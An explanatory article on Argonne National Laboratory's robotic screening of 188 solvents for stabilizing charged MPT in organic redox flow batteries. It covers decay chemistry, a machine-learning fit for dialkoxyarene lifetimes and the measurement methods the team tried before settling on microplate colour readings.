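# Argonne's robotic search for stable battery solvents: 6,000 experiments and the limit they revealed

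## What Argonne reported and the battery it concerns

A redox flow battery stores energy in tanks of liquid, which pumps send through a cell when the battery charges or discharges. In organic flow batteries, carbon-based molecules in the liquid carry the charge. These batteries could store solar and wind power for the grid, but the charged molecules react with their surroundings, so the charge fades too soon. *Autonomous discovery-driven Argonne study inspires paradigm shift in battery research*, a January 2026 press release from Argonne National Laboratory, describes an unusually large attempt to slow that loss. Chemists at the laboratory, a U.S. Department of Energy research centre outside Chicago, ran more than 6,000 experiments in five months, with robots mixing the samples and machine learning helping to choose them.

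The team asked whether the right solvent could make the charged molecules much more stable. *Organic redox batteries* (Canter, 2026), an interview with the lead author, Lily Robertson, reports that the chemists listed over 540 candidate solvents and tested 188 of them. Only three, all fluorinated, did substantially better than acetonitrile, the usual solvent in such batteries. Argonne describes a "fundamental barrier", a stronger claim than the tally alone can support.

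Each of the 6,000 experiments used one small well in a plastic or glass-coated plate. The well held one mixture, and an instrument tracked the mixture's colour over time. That is about 32 experiments for each solvent tested. The team had only a model's predictions for the remaining 350 or so candidates.

### Who did the work and when they published it

Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues (2024) presented the first results in *Data-Driven Acceleration of Battery Reactivity Models from Molecules to Discovery*, at a Materials Research Society meeting in Boston on 4 December 2024, more than a year before the announcement. By then the group had run more than 2,500 experiments and sampled a fifth of a list of over 500 candidates. The presentation was hopeful, reporting that the models had picked out several new stable molecules and that tests had confirmed them. The full paper reported more than twice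 as many experiments, with about a third of the solvents sampled, and mainly emphasized a limit rather than new molecules.

That paper appeared in 2025 in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* (volume 147, issue 41) under a title that begins "High-Throughput Discovery Illuminates Design Principles and Limits". Its six authors are Lily Robertson, Ilya Shkrob, Ryan Lewis, Logan Ward, Rafael Vescovi and Benjamin Diroll. Argonne's press release omits Ward from both its list of authors and its list of additional contributors. The omission matters because Ward did the machine learning in a study that the laboratory advertised as a success of artificial intelligence.

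Two companion papers followed in June 2026. *From machine learning to chemical insight* (Zhang, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), published on 8 June, examines a different family of charge-carrying molecules, the dialkoxyarenes, and uses the robotic study to help explain how those molecules lose their charge. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026), published on 23 June, describes how the group built its robotic laboratory and which measurement methods it tried and abandoned. According to that paper's list of contributions, Robertson and Shkrob designed the experimental workflows, Vescovi and Lewis worked with others on the robots and their software, Diroll helped develop the optical measurements, and Ward analysed the data with machine learning. Canter's interview came out in July.

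Funding for the research came from Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a programme that lets national laboratories spend part of their budgets on projects they choose. The Department of Energy's Office of Basic Energy Sciences paid for the work at Argonne's Center for Nanoscale Materials, where the group ran its first trials with a plate reader.

Argonne National Laboratory ran the experiments in RAPID-200, one of several laboratories it calls Robotic Autonomous Platforms for Innovative Discovery. *Inside Argonne's push toward autonomous scientific discovery* describes a white-walled room there, about the size of an elementary school classroom. Studying slow decay requires following samples over time. In *Q&A with chemist Ilya Shkrob on autonomous discovery at Argonne*, Shkrob says RAPID-200 can follow a sample for hours, days or weeks, whereas many automated laboratories screen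 materials for properties that show up at once.

Argonne's chemists call the set-up a self-driving laboratory, meaning that robots run experiments and software decides, wholly or partly, which come next. In this case, software made only part of that decision. People drew up the list of solvents, bought the chemicals, often from small vendors, and removed the dissolved air from them by hand.

### How a redox flow battery works

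"Redox" is short for reduction and oxidation. Oxidation is the loss of an electron, and reduction is the gain of one. Molecules that can repeatedly gain and lose electrons can store electricity. Chemists who work on organic flow batteries call them redoxmers.

The battery has two tanks, one for each side of the cell. The liquid on the positive side is the catholyte, and the liquid on the negative side is the anolyte. Both words can also refer to the redoxmers in those liquids. In the cell, a membrane separates the two electrodes. It lets small ions through and should hold the redoxmers back. A large battery has a stack of many such cells.

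To charge the battery, pumps push both liquids through the cell while an outside source, such as a solar farm, drives a current. At the positive electrode, a catholyte molecule loses an electron. The electron travels through the wire to the negative electrode, where an anolyte molecule takes it up. If both molecules started out neutral, the catholyte molecule now has a positive charge and the anolyte molecule a negative one. For each electron that moves through the wire, an ion crosses the membrane to keep the two liquids electrically balanced. The pumps then return the liquids to their tanks.

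Discharge reverses these steps. The anolyte molecule gives its extra electron to the negative electrode. The electron then flows through the external circuit, where it does useful work, to the positive electrode, where it replaces the electron the catholyte molecule lost. Both molecules are then neutral and can be charged again.

The electrodes don't have to change during this cycle because they only pass electrons to and from the liquid. Dagar and Matson (2025), in *Assessment Methods for Identifying Suitable Charge Carriers for Non-aqueous Redox Flow Batteries*, explain that this suits the grid because energy and power can be scaled separately, which is hard in a lithium-ion battery, where the solid electrodes hold the energy. The size of a flow battery's tanks sets how much energy it holds, and the size of its stack sets how fast it can deliver that energy. An operator who wants ten hours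 of storage instead of five can, in principle, keep the stack and double the liquid.

The liquid contains a redoxmer, a supporting salt and a solvent. The redoxmer carries the charge. The salt makes the liquid conduct, and its ions balance the charges that build up on the redoxmers. The solvent dissolves both and makes up most of what surrounds a charged molecule. A litre of pure acetonitrile contains about 19 moles of solvent, while Dagar and Matson put typical solubilities for charge carriers in organic solvents at 0.2 to 0.4 moles per litre. Even at the upper end, there are nearly fifty solvent molecules for every redoxmer. A solvent that reacts only rarely with charged molecules can therefore still do a lot of damage over months.

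The Argonne study concerns the charged catholyte molecule. Electrons in stable organic molecules nearly always come in pairs. Removing one leaves a molecule with a positive charge and an unpaired electron, which chemists call a radical cation. Most radical cations quickly react by taking an electron from a neighbouring molecule, losing a fragment or bonding to something nearby. A useful catholyte must form a radical cation that does none of these things for a very long time.

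### Why use an organic solvent at all

Water is cheap, does not burn and conducts well with a salt dissolved in it, but a voltage above about 1.23 V can split it into hydrogen and oxygen. The splitting is slow on some electrodes, so a water-based battery can somewhat exceed that limit. Dagar and Matson give examples of 1.4 V for a water-based flow battery and 2.2 V for a battery with an organic solvent. Canter gives a figure of up to 6 V for organic solvents, but that is better read as an upper bound than as the voltage of a working battery.

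A higher voltage means more energy from each electron. Dagar and Matson write the energy that a battery can store per unit of volume as

energy density = n × F × V × C × (volume of active liquid ÷ total volume),

where n is the number of electrons that each redoxmer carries, F is Faraday's constant (the charge on a mole of electrons), V is the cell voltage and C is the concentration of the redoxmer. The active liquid is the liquid on one side of the battery. Going from 1.4 V to 2.2 V at the same concentration therefore raises the stored energy by 57 per cent.

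But the concentration is usually not the same. With one electron per molecule, two equal tanks and 0.4 moles per litre, a 2.2 V battery would hold about 12 watt-hours per litre. A water-based battery at 1.4 V with one mole per litre would hold about 19. So the higher voltage leads to more stored energy per litre only if the redoxmer also dissolves well. Zhang and colleagues make the same point when they call the higher voltage an "advertised advantage". Argonne also cites cost, since organic redoxmers consist of abundant and inexpensive elements.

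To raise the voltage, chemists look for catholytes that hold their electrons more tightly. Once such a molecule has lost an electron, it also pulls harder on the electrons of everything around it, including the solvent. Robertson told Canter that the redoxmers that store the most energy also tend to be very reactive. For years chemists tried to solve this problem by redesigning the redoxmer. Far fewer had asked what the solvent could do, which is the question behind the 6,000 experiments. Robertson and colleagues note that earlier automated work on organic flow batteries had mostly dealt with solubility or with making new redoxmers.

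### How long the charge has to last

The usual measure of stability is the half-life, the time in which half of the charged molecules disappear. If the decay follows a simple exponential curve, the fraction left after a time t is one half raised to the power t divided by the half-life. Real samples do not always follow this curve, and Robertson and colleagues describe fitting their earlier decay curves with a sum of several exponentials, but the simple formula gives a rough estimate. A tank of charged liquid would keep about 37 per cent of its charge after a month if the half-life were 500 hours, and about 90 per cent if it were 5,000 hours. In the Argonne interview, Shkrob says the molecules must stay stable for thousands of hours.

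Grid operators need more than that, because they expect equipment to work for many years. Suppose every reaction destroyed the redoxmer for good, and each molecule spent half its time charged. For 80% of the material to remain after ten years, the redoxmer would need a half-life of about 15 years in its charged state. Chemists can't wait that long, so they have to infer long lifetimes from shorter tests.

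Not every reaction does destroy the redoxmer, though, which is why chemists keep two kinds of lifetime apart. Calendar life is how long a charged liquid keeps in storage. Cycle life is how many charges and discharges a cell survives. It would be natural to expect a molecule that does well on one to do well on the other. Zhang and colleagues measured both for eleven dialkoxyarenes in acetonitrile with a lithium salt and found no obvious relation:

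| Dialkoxyarene (its two side groups) | Half-life of the radical cation, hours | Cycles before a tenth of the capacity was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Methyl and methyl | 26.5 | 573 |
| Methyl and ethyl | 365.2 | 300 |
| Methyl and isopropyl | 213.5 | 9 |
| Benzyl and benzyl | 19.5 | 3 |

At the rate that Zhang and colleagues used, a full cycle took roughly 20 minutes, so the 573 cycles in the first row lasted about 190 hours, seven times the half-life. This is possible because a charged molecule can lose its charge to the surrounding liquid and turn back into the uncharged molecule it came from. Chemists call this loss of charge neutralization. The stored energy is gone, but if the molecule survives, it can be charged again. The result in the third row has a different cause. Small amounts of insoluble by-products can coat an electrode and stop the cell while most of the redoxmer is still intact.

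Argonne's robots measured only how fast charged molecules disappeared from a standing liquid. The wells had no electrodes, and the robots ran no charge-discharge cycles. The results therefore bear on calendar life, and a solvent that did well in the screen could still fail in a working cell.

### Why the team chose MPT and acetonitrile

Every test in the screen used the radical cation of the same redoxmer, 10-methylphenothiazine (MPT). In MPT, a nitrogen atom and a sulphur atom link two benzene rings into a three-ring structure, with a methyl group on the nitrogen. Zhang and colleagues list phenothiazines, cyclopropenium cations and their own dialkoxyarenes among the few families of molecules that make attractive catholytes.

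Robertson gave Canter three reasons for the choice. MPT is easy to make in high yield, which helps when thousands of wells need filling. Its radical cation has a strong colour, so an instrument that measures absorbed light can follow the decay without opening the sample. It was also already known to be stable. Stability helps when comparing solvents, because a molecule that quickly fell apart by itself would do so in any liquid and hide the differences between them. It also makes the tests slow. Robertson and colleagues remark that good electrolytes take a long time to characterize because they are stable.

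Using one redoxmer throughout made the solvents comparable but narrowed the result. The same solvents might rank differently with a radical cation that pulls harder on electrons than MPT's. The screen did not cover the anolyte side, where the charged molecules have gained an electron and would react in other ways.

The baseline was acetonitrile, a molecule of two carbon atoms, three hydrogens and a nitrogen. According to Canter, it is the most common solvent for catholytes, so it is the practical standard for judging new ones. It is not ideal for a large installation, because it catches fire easily and boils at about 82 °C. A less flammable solvent with a higher boiling point might have been useful even if it were no more stable. But acetonitrile is exceptionally stable, which Robertson attributes to unfavourable energetics for homolysis, in which a bond breaks and each fragment keeps one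 of the two electrons.

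## How charged molecules lose their charge in a solvent

Before comparing solvents, the Argonne chemists had to find out why the molecules were losing their charge. They mixed charged MPT with solvents and tracked the mixtures with nuclear magnetic resonance, which identifies molecules from the magnetic signals of their atomic nuclei. Argonne National Laboratory reports that the charged molecules became neutral as they broke up solvent molecules.

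The chemists had to infer the decay from its other products. Robertson and colleagues explain that neither the radical cation nor the neutral molecule shows up in such a spectrum while both are present, because electrons jump between them so quickly that the signals blur. Still, the result gave the chemists a reason to screen solvents, since changing the solvent would probably have made much less difference if charged MPT had fallen apart by itself.

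### How a radical cation breaks up a solvent molecule

Homolysis leaves both fragments of a broken bond with an unpaired electron, which makes them radicals. It usually takes a lot of energy. It takes much less if another radical is on hand to bond with one of the fragments. When that fragment is a hydrogen atom, chemists call the reaction hydrogen-atom abstraction. The textbook example is a chlorine atom meeting methane:

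Cl• + CH₄ → HCl + •CH₃

The dots mark unpaired electrons. One of methane's carbon–hydrogen bonds splits, and the hydrogen atom pairs its electron with chlorine's to make hydrogen chloride. The carbon keeps the other electron, leaving a methyl radical, which will react with something else. The reaction works because forming the hydrogen–chlorine bond releases nearly as much energy as was needed to break the carbon–hydrogen bond.

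Without such help, the same kind of split in acetonitrile would be

CH₃CN → H• + •CH₂CN

and would cost about 400 kilojoules per mole. Canter reports a stability of more than 500 hours for acetonitrile. By the standard formula linking energy barriers to reaction rates, a half-life of 500 hours at room temperature corresponds to a barrier of about 110 kilojoules per mole, and one a thousand times as long to about 127. At 400 kilojoules per mole, the bond would practically never break on its own. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that acetonitrile does split in the slowest reactions of charged phenothiazines, the family that includes MPT. The charged molecule must therefore be forming a new bond as the old one gives way. The formula also shows why small differences between solvents matter so much: raising the barrier by 6 kilojoules per mole makes the half-life about ten times as long.

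Zhang and colleagues also name the product that contains the new bond, a sulfonium ion. Such an ion contains a positively charged sulphur atom with three bonds to carbon. The sulphur in MPT normally has two, one to each benzene ring, so the third must lead to a piece of the solvent. The simplest balanced reaction for acetonitrile would use up two charged molecules:

2 MPT•⁺ + CH₃CN → [MPT–CH₂CN]⁺ + MPT + H⁺

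The solvent fragment bonds to the sulfur of one radical cation. The hydrogen leaves as a proton, and its electron goes to the other radical cation, which becomes neutral MPT. This leaves no unpaired electrons. The liquid still contains two positive charges, but they are now on a sulfonium ion and a proton, so the battery can no longer use them as it would use charged MPT.

Some of the sulfonium ions later decay back to the parent molecule. This requires the sulfur's third bond to break, with the sulfur keeping both bonding electrons. The redoxmer then survives, but the solvent is permanently damaged. Such a molecule would appear lost in a measurement that tracks only the radical cation.

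Acetonitrile resists these reactions well because it does not easily lose an electron or split a bond, the two processes involved in the unfavourable energetics that Robertson cited to Canter. It gives up an electron only at voltages far above those that charge a phenothiazine. It also has few bonds to attack: three identical carbon–hydrogen bonds, one carbon–carbon bond and a very strong carbon–nitrogen triple bond. The triple-bonded group draws electrons away from the neighbouring carbon, which makes the hydrogens there less likely to react with a positively charged radical. In an ether, the oxygen stabilizes the radical that forms when a neighbouring carbon loses a hydrogen atom, so that carbon–hydrogen bond breaks more easily.

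How long a charged redoxmer keeps its charge also depends on its structure. *A quantitative metric for organic radical stability and persistence* (S. V., St. John and Paton, 2021) argues that a long-lived radical needs an unpaired electron that is spread out, which lowers the radical's energy, and something that keeps other molecules away from the reactive spot. Many radicals that have the spread-out electron but lack this protection last less than a millisecond. In charged MPT the unpaired electron spreads over the three rings, but no bulky group covers the sulphur atom, where the solvent fragment attaches.

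### Charge loss that does not start with the solvent

Charged molecules also react with one another. In disproportionation, one radical cation takes an electron from another, giving one neutral and one doubly charged molecule:

2 M•⁺ ⇌ M + M²⁺

The reaction is reversible, and at equilibrium nearly all the charged molecules are radical cations. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetic Control over Disproportionation Stabilizes Wurster's Blue Catholyte*, studied it in Wurster's blue, the first radical ion chemists identified, and in four related molecules. In all five, removing a second electron took at least 0.5 V more than removing the first. That gap allows only about six doubly charged molecules for every 100,000 radical cations. But the doubly charged form of Wurster's blue is unstable and soon loses a proton or a methyl group. More radical cations then react to restore the equilibrium,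 so they gradually disappear.

Charged molecules decay faster in concentrated solutions because two of them have to meet. At 0.05 moles per litre in acetonitrile with a lithium salt, Wurster's blue had a half-life of 16.5 hours. With an organic salt, the half-life was 12 hours, and it fell below one hour when the radical cation made up a quarter of the molecules in the mixture.

Fang and colleagues slowed the reaction by attaching bulky groups that keep the charged molecules from lying face to face. Replacing two methyl groups with benzene rings raised the half-life to 230 hours. Replacing the other two with ether chains raised it to 2,295 hours, and longer chains raised it to 3,882 hours, or 162 days. They measured these half-lives in acetonitrile, so some redoxmers can last well beyond a few hundred hours in that solvent. However, the longest-lived molecule stores less energy because it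 gives up its electron at a potential about half a volt lower than the dialkoxyarenes do. Once charged, it should also pull electrons from the solvent less strongly.

Disproportionation is probably a smaller problem in phenothiazines. Kaur, Harris and colleagues (2020) examined MEEPT in *Quantifying Environmental Effects on the Solution and Solid-State Stability*. MEEPT has the same three rings as MPT but an ether chain in place of the methyl group. Removing its second electron takes about 0.68 V more than removing its first, which would allow only two doubly charged molecules per million radical cations.

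Kaur and colleagues ran into a different problem, trace impurities. They dissolved charged MEEPT in acetonitrile at five concentrations and measured its colour for three hours. By the end, 82% of the colour remained at 0.1 millimoles per litre and 99% at 10 millimoles per litre. About 0.02 millimoles per litre of some reactive substance would explain the loss in the dilute sample, and the same amount would hardly show in the concentrated one. The substance was probably not water, since adding up to 5,000 parts per million of water had no visible effect in a separate electrode test. The Joint Center for Energy Storage Research (JCESR), a federally funded programme led by Argonne, also found that impurities set off decay at low concentrations in higher-voltage catholytes.

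Concentration therefore helps chemists tell the two causes apart, because diluting the solution raises the share of charge lost to impurities and lowers the share lost to disproportionation.

The negative ion that balances the charge, called the counter-ion, can matter just as much. Kaur and colleagues made four salts of charged MEEPT that differed only in this ion, dissolved them in acetonitrile and waited seven weeks. The losses of colour were:

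| Counter-ion | Charged MEEPT lost after seven weeks |
|---|---|
| Bis(trifluoromethanesulfonyl)imide (TFSI) | 20% |
| Hexafluorophosphate | 32% |
| Perchlorate | 69% |
| Tetrafluoroborate | 88% |

If the decay was exponential, these figures imply half-lives from about 380 to about 3,700 hours, a tenfold range for the same redoxmer in the same solvent. The chemists made the best and third-best salts with silver compounds and two others with nitrosonium compounds, so the ranking does not follow the method of preparation, though leftover reagents could in principle explain some of the range. The radical cation was also most stable with TFSI in a separate test that generated it at an electrode.

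In the worst case, a seven-week-old tetrafluoroborate solution, 88% of the MEEPT radical cations were gone, but Kaur and colleagues found signs that only about 10% of the MEEPT had decomposed. The rest of the lost cations had mostly returned to the neutral molecule, so most of the charge loss had not destroyed the redoxmer. A comparison of solvents therefore has to use the same salt throughout, and a ranking obtained with one salt may not hold with another.

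### Eleven similar molecules with very different lifetimes

Zhang and colleagues' study of eleven dialkoxyarenes shows what happens when several of these reactions compete. Each molecule has a benzene ring with two oxygen atoms attached on opposite sides, and each oxygen carries a side group. Two tert-butyl groups, which are bulky clusters of four carbon atoms, shield the ring. The molecules differ only in the side groups on their oxygens.

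The chemists charged each molecule in acetonitrile containing a lithium TFSI salt and tracked the resulting radical cations for days with electron paramagnetic resonance, which detects unpaired electrons. Most of the decay curves had a fast part and a slow part. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fast part to impurities and use the half-life of the slow part as the molecule's half-life. For the cycling tests, they filled both sides of a small cell with the same redoxmer, so that one side charged while the other discharged.

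| Side groups | Half-life of the slow part, hours | Share of the decay in the fast part | Cycles before a tenth of the capacity was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl and methyl | 26.5 | 80.0% | 573 |
| Methyl and ethyl | 365.2 | 5.4% | 300 |
| Ethyl and ethyl | 208 | 11.0% | 337 |
| Methyl and n-propyl | 86.3 | differed between two runs | 255 |
| n-Propyl and n-propyl | 248.6 | 18.5% | 140 |
| Methyl and isopropyl | 213.5 | 12.4% | 9 |
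| Isopropyl and isopropyl | 312.9 | 23.6% | 210 |
| Methyl and sec-butyl | 19.5 | no fast part | 160 |
| sec-Butyl and sec-butyl | 23.7 | no fast part | 341 |
| Methyl and benzyl | 5.6 | 15.6% | 27 |
| Benzyl and benzyl | 19.5 | 12.6% | 3 |

The half-lives range from 5.6 to 365 hours and the cycle counts from 3 to 573. The linear correlation between the two is 0.01, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

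The first row needs caution because only a fifth of that molecule's decay occurred in the slow part, and half of its charge was gone after about seven and a half hours. The solution contained 20 millimoles of redoxmer per litre. If each impurity molecule consumed one charge, the liquid must have held 16 millimoles of impurities per litre, hundreds of times the amount that would explain the losses Kaur and colleagues reported. Some other reaction may have contributed. Leaving this molecule out raises the correlation to 0.3, which chance could easily produce with ten molecules, so the main conclusion still holds.

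Zhang and colleagues explain the scatter by three reactions that affect the two lifetimes differently. The longer-lived radical cations are lost from the standing liquid mainly by neutralization, which restores the original molecule and so hardly shortens the cycle life. The neutralizing electron probably comes from acetonitrile, since the salt is an unlikely source. Further evidence for acetonitrile's involvement is a by-product that appears to be a benzoxazole, although the chemists could not rule out a closely related structure. The benzoxazole ring forms when acetonitrile joins the molecule at an oxygen atom and a tert-butyl group leaves. They suggest that acetonitrile first bonds to the oxygen to form an oxonium ion, the oxygen counterpart of the sulfonium ion in MPT, and that some of it later turns back into the redoxmer. They call this speculation, and much of the support for it comes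 from the analogy with MPT.

In the second reaction, O-dealkylation, a side group breaks away from its oxygen as a positive ion. The rest of the molecule becomes a phenol or a quinone and can no longer serve as a catholyte. Benzyl groups leave most readily because they carry a positive charge well. The chemists found the missing benzyl group attached to a fragment of acetonitrile, which had captured it. When this reaction is fast, it shortens both lifetimes, and the two benzyl compounds did badly on both.

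The third reaction, deprotection, removes one of the tert-butyl shields. It affects fewer than 2 to 5% of the molecules and barely changes the half-life. But an unshielded ring can bond to other rings, and the growing chains may settle on the electrode as an insoluble film. Except with the benzyl compounds, more than 90% of the redoxmer was still in the cell when the cell had lost a tenth of its capacity. The voltage needed to charge the cell rose slowly at first and then suddenly. In some cells it recovered after one to three hours of rest, which is consistent with the film slowly dissolving.

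This explains the broad pattern but not every row. A molecule with one methyl and one isopropyl group survived 9 cycles, while one with two isopropyl groups survived 210. The listed reactions don't explain why one isopropyl group is so much worse than two.

### How far a fit to eleven molecules can be trusted

Zhang and colleagues used machine learning to find out which features of the molecules control each lifetime. They described every molecule by numbers called descriptors, such as the length of a bond or the charge on an atom. More than 1,200 standard descriptors of the uncharged molecules worked poorly, and it took five or six of them to fit eleven measurements well. Guided by the known decay reactions, the chemists then calculated 100 new descriptors, many of them for the radical cations themselves.

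A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, chose among these 100 descriptors. It began with random sets of descriptors and used each set to fit a linear equation to the data. In every round it ranked 50 sets by their error and picked ten, favouring the best. It then swapped descriptors between them, replaced two in each set at random and began the next round. It usually settled on a best set within 100 to 2,000 rounds.

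For each lifetime, the best three descriptors fitted the data closely:

| Lifetime | Descriptors chosen | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle life | Charge on a tert-butyl carbon; charge on the first carbon of a side group; length of the bond between ring and oxygen | 96.7% |
| Calendar life (logarithm of the half-life) | Charge on the first carbon of a side group; how unevenly the unpaired electron is spread over the ring; a measure of the molecule's width | 98% |

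The choices make chemical sense. The two charges in the first row belong to the atoms that leave in deprotection and O-dealkylation. Zhang and colleagues interpret the molecule's width as a sign of how easily acetonitrile can reach the oxygen.

But a close fit is easy to get with few molecules and many descriptors. One hundred descriptors can form 161,700 sets of three. If the descriptors were random numbers, about one set in 67,000 would explain 96.7% of the variation in eleven measurements, so two or three sets would be expected to do so by chance. For the 98% fit, the expected number is about 0.4. Real descriptors overlap, which reduces the effective number of sets, and the chemists chose theirs for good reasons. Even so, the percentages by themselves are weak evidence that the algorithm found the true causes.

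The data are also less precise than the fit's typical half-life error of about 20% suggests. Zhang and colleagues give two half-lives for the compound with two benzyl groups, 19.5 hours in the main table and 10.4 hours in the supporting information. They also give two for the methyl and sec-butyl compound, 19.5 and 16.5 hours.

The signs in the equations also make a simple chemical interpretation harder. A higher charge on the first carbon of a side group goes with a shorter cycle life but a longer calendar life, whereas O-dealkylation should shorten both. This could be because the two equations use the carbon on different side groups, or because the other descriptors in an equation can flip a sign.

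Zhang and colleagues tested how stable the choice of descriptors was by repeating the search 200 times, each time with 90% of the data. The original three came up more prominently than any others, but half of the new sets shared no descriptor with the original set. The chemists argue that this matters little because different descriptors can carry nearly the same information, and the sets were similar by a measure that allows for such overlap. However, with only eleven molecules, each search left out about one, so the 200 searches covered few distinct data sets. The test also didn't check whether the equation could predict the lifetime of a new molecule. The chemists warn that new data could lead to a different set of descriptors.

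The dialkoxyarene equations cover a single family, so predicting the stability of molecules from another family would be a harder test. JCESR's *Cross-Platform Classifier for Electrochemical Stability* describes a formula, found by a different algorithm, that used the same combination of descriptors to sort two unrelated families of redoxmers by stability. The evidence for the three competing reactions is stronger than the evidence for the equations, because the chemists recovered the phenol, the quinone and the unshielded ring from their cells.

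## How the robotic laboratory measured thousands of decay reactions

Each half-life in the dialkoxyarene study came from days of readings on an instrument that measures one sample at a time, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of solvents. The best solvents also take the longest to test. After one day, a sample with a half-life of 50 hours has lost 28% of its charged molecules, and one with a half-life of 500 hours has lost 3.3%. With a half-life of 5,000 hours, the loss is 0.3%, which is too small for an instrument accurate to 1% to detect.

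Waiting longer makes the loss easier to see, but it also gives air more time to get in, and oxygen destroys the charge. For example, if an 80-microlitre sample contained one millimole of charged molecules per litre, and each oxygen molecule removed one charge, about 10 microlitres of air (a fifth of a drop) would discharge the whole sample. A seal that works for an afternoon may therefore let in too much air over a month, and air is most likely to spoil the most stable samples because they take the longest to measure.

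Robertson and colleagues describe four methods that the group tried in turn:

| Method | What it detects | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Electron paramagnetic resonance | Unpaired electrons, and so the radical cation itself | 15 combinations of redoxmer and electrolyte in four months |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance | Hydrogen nuclei in the reaction products | 3 to 5 minutes per spectrum, about 10 samples at once |
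| Gas chromatography | The amount of each reaction product | 15 minutes per sample, 500 injections in 50 days |
| Light absorption in microplates | The colour of the radical cation | 768 samples per week |

### Why three established methods were too slow

The group usually used electron paramagnetic resonance. In a magnetic field of the right strength, unpaired electrons absorb microwaves, and the total absorption is proportional to their number. The instrument records the slope of the absorption as the field changes, so the chemists integrate the signal twice to find how many radical cations are left. Most decay products have only paired electrons and give no signal, so this gives a direct count of the radical cations, with little room for misinterpretation.

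The method is hard to scale up because the samples are prepared by hand. Inside a glovebox, a sealed chamber with built-in gloves, a chemist uses a long needle to fill a glass capillary one millimetre wide. The capillary goes into a special tube with a Teflon piston, which keeps air out for the one to four weeks that a measurement takes. In an earlier project, the group had used this method to study 15 combinations of redoxmer and electrolyte. Their half-lives added up to about 3,110 hours, an average of 207, and the measurements took four months of instrument time. At that pace, testing each of the 188 solvents in the Argonne screen just once would have taken more than four years. Upgrading the equipment to handle many samples would have been expensive.

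The chemists next turned to nuclear magnetic resonance because they had recently acquired a benchtop instrument with a robotic arm that could load 120 sample tubes. Rapid electron exchange hides both forms of the redoxmer, so they tracked the decay indirectly, using a reaction product whose signal changes position depending on how many radical cations surround it. The signal drifts as the radical cations disappear, and its position shows how far the decay has gone.

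To check the benchtop instrument, the researchers ran the same kind of experiment on a much stronger one, which was available for long runs only at weekends. The two gave similar decay curves. The benchtop instrument could follow the signals of hydrogen atoms outside the benzene rings well enough to time the reaction, although it could not separate the signals of those on the rings.

The number of samples was a bigger problem. Loading a tube and recording its spectrum took 3 to 5 minutes, so one round of all 120 tubes would have taken 6 to 10 hours. That gap hardly matters for a slow reaction, but a fast one could be largely over before the arm returned. The team wrote scheduling software that estimated how quickly each sample was changing and sent the arm back more often to the fastest. Even then, the chemists struggled to follow more than ten samples at once unless they staggered the starting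 times so that only two or three were in their fast phase at a time.

The spectra were also hard for software to read. Hydrogen atoms in different parts of a molecule give separate signals, and neighbouring hydrogens split these into clusters of lines. In a mixture of products, the clusters overlap. Some lines also moved as the solution changed and molecules picked up protons, while others did not. The team used machine learning to group lines that moved at similar rates, but the results were too ambiguous to use without a chemist's supervision. Techniques for collapsing each cluster into one line also need an expert to adjust them.

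Standard tube caps let in air, and the robotic gripper could not handle the airtight tubes that chemists normally use. The team improvised a plug from a silicone rubber cone and melted paraffin wax. It kept the samples adequately sealed for one to three months, but someone had to make each seal by hand. The team later worked with a manufacturer, Norell, on tubes and caps that suit both robots and air-free chemistry. Nuclear magnetic resonance remained useful for identifying the reactions, but the team did not use it to time thousands of them.

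Gas chromatography avoids the overlapping lines. The instrument vaporizes a small sample and sends it through a long, narrow column, from which different substances emerge at different times. A flame at the end burns each substance and produces an electrical signal that shows how much there was. The chemists added a mass spectrometer, which identifies substances by the masses of their fragments. In one test, the chemists used this method to measure separate lifetimes for two redoxmers in the same solution, which would have been hard to do by measuring colour.

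Many battery salts would clog the column, so the chemists switched to charging the redoxmer with PIFA, an iodine-compound oxidizer that left no such salts behind. Air was harder to deal with. Each time the instrument took a sample, its needle pierced the vial's soft seal and let air in. A nitrogen-filled canopy over the instrument made the results more reproducible but did not stop the leak.

To keep air from affecting the results, the team had a robot prepare fresh batches of vials instead of using the same ones for the whole experiment. Each of the four chemical systems had eight series of five vials. The 500 injections over 50 days were spread across these 160 vials, so each was pierced only about three times. The decay curves were accurate, but all this work covered only four systems. Preparing so many duplicates took more effort than the separations, which would have filled only about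 125 hours and left the column idle for most of the 50 days. In a much larger campaign, the column would have been a limit too, because one reading of 768 samples at 15 minutes each would take eight days.

Electrode tests are a much quicker alternative. Kaur and colleagues tested MEEPT with a rotating disc that turned neutral molecules into radical cations and a surrounding ring that detected the cations still intact after moving the short distance outwards. JCESR has since automated a similar measurement with microscopic electrodes, at redoxmer concentrations of up to 0.5 moles per litre, which is close to what a working battery would need. A test that lasts seconds can reveal faster side reactions, but it cannot directly measure the slow decay that limits storage over weeks, because a sample with a half-life of 500 hours loses less than one molecule in a million per second.

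### Measuring colour in 384 wells

Measuring how the colour of charged MPT fades provides much less chemical detail than the other methods. It shows that the radical cation has disappeared, but not whether it became neutral MPT, a sulfonium ion or something else. But one instrument can follow hundreds of samples at once.

Earlier studies had measured colour one sample at a time. Kaur and colleagues, for example, put each solution in a cuvette, a small transparent cell, and took readings once a week for most of their seven-week test. Over such periods, seals can loosen and solvent can evaporate. The Argonne team instead used a microplate reader, an instrument from biomedical research that laboratories use to run many small tests side by side. It shines light through each well in a tray of small wells, called a microplate, and measures how much comes out.

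For the first trials, the chemists filled plates by hand in a glovebox, covered them with a thin film that resists organic solvents and carried them to a reader in an ordinary room. The data looked promising, but the control wells, which contained charged molecules in acetonitrile without a test solvent, were losing their colour from the top down. This pattern showed that air was passing through the film and spreading into the liquid. If the chemists had measured only the total colour, they might have blamed the loss on the acetonitrile.

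The team chose to remove the air rather than use a better film, which might have slowed the leak. They bought a reader small enough to fit in a nitrogen-filled glovebox and placed it inside. With nitrogen on both sides of the film, a small leak no longer brings in oxygen.

The final line worked as follows:

1. People removed the dissolved air from the chemicals.
2. In the glovebox, an OT-2 robot from the company Opentrons used pipettes to combine the charged MPT solution with the test solvents and, in some later experiments, a liquid salt.
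3. The robot dispensed the mixtures into the 384 wells of a microplate, which then received a transparent seal.
4. One of two plate readers measured the light absorbed by each well repeatedly, shaking the plate between readings.
5. Software turned the readings into decay rates, which Argonne National Laboratory says the team compared with the rate in a baseline solvent. Machine learning then used the results to help choose the next solvents.

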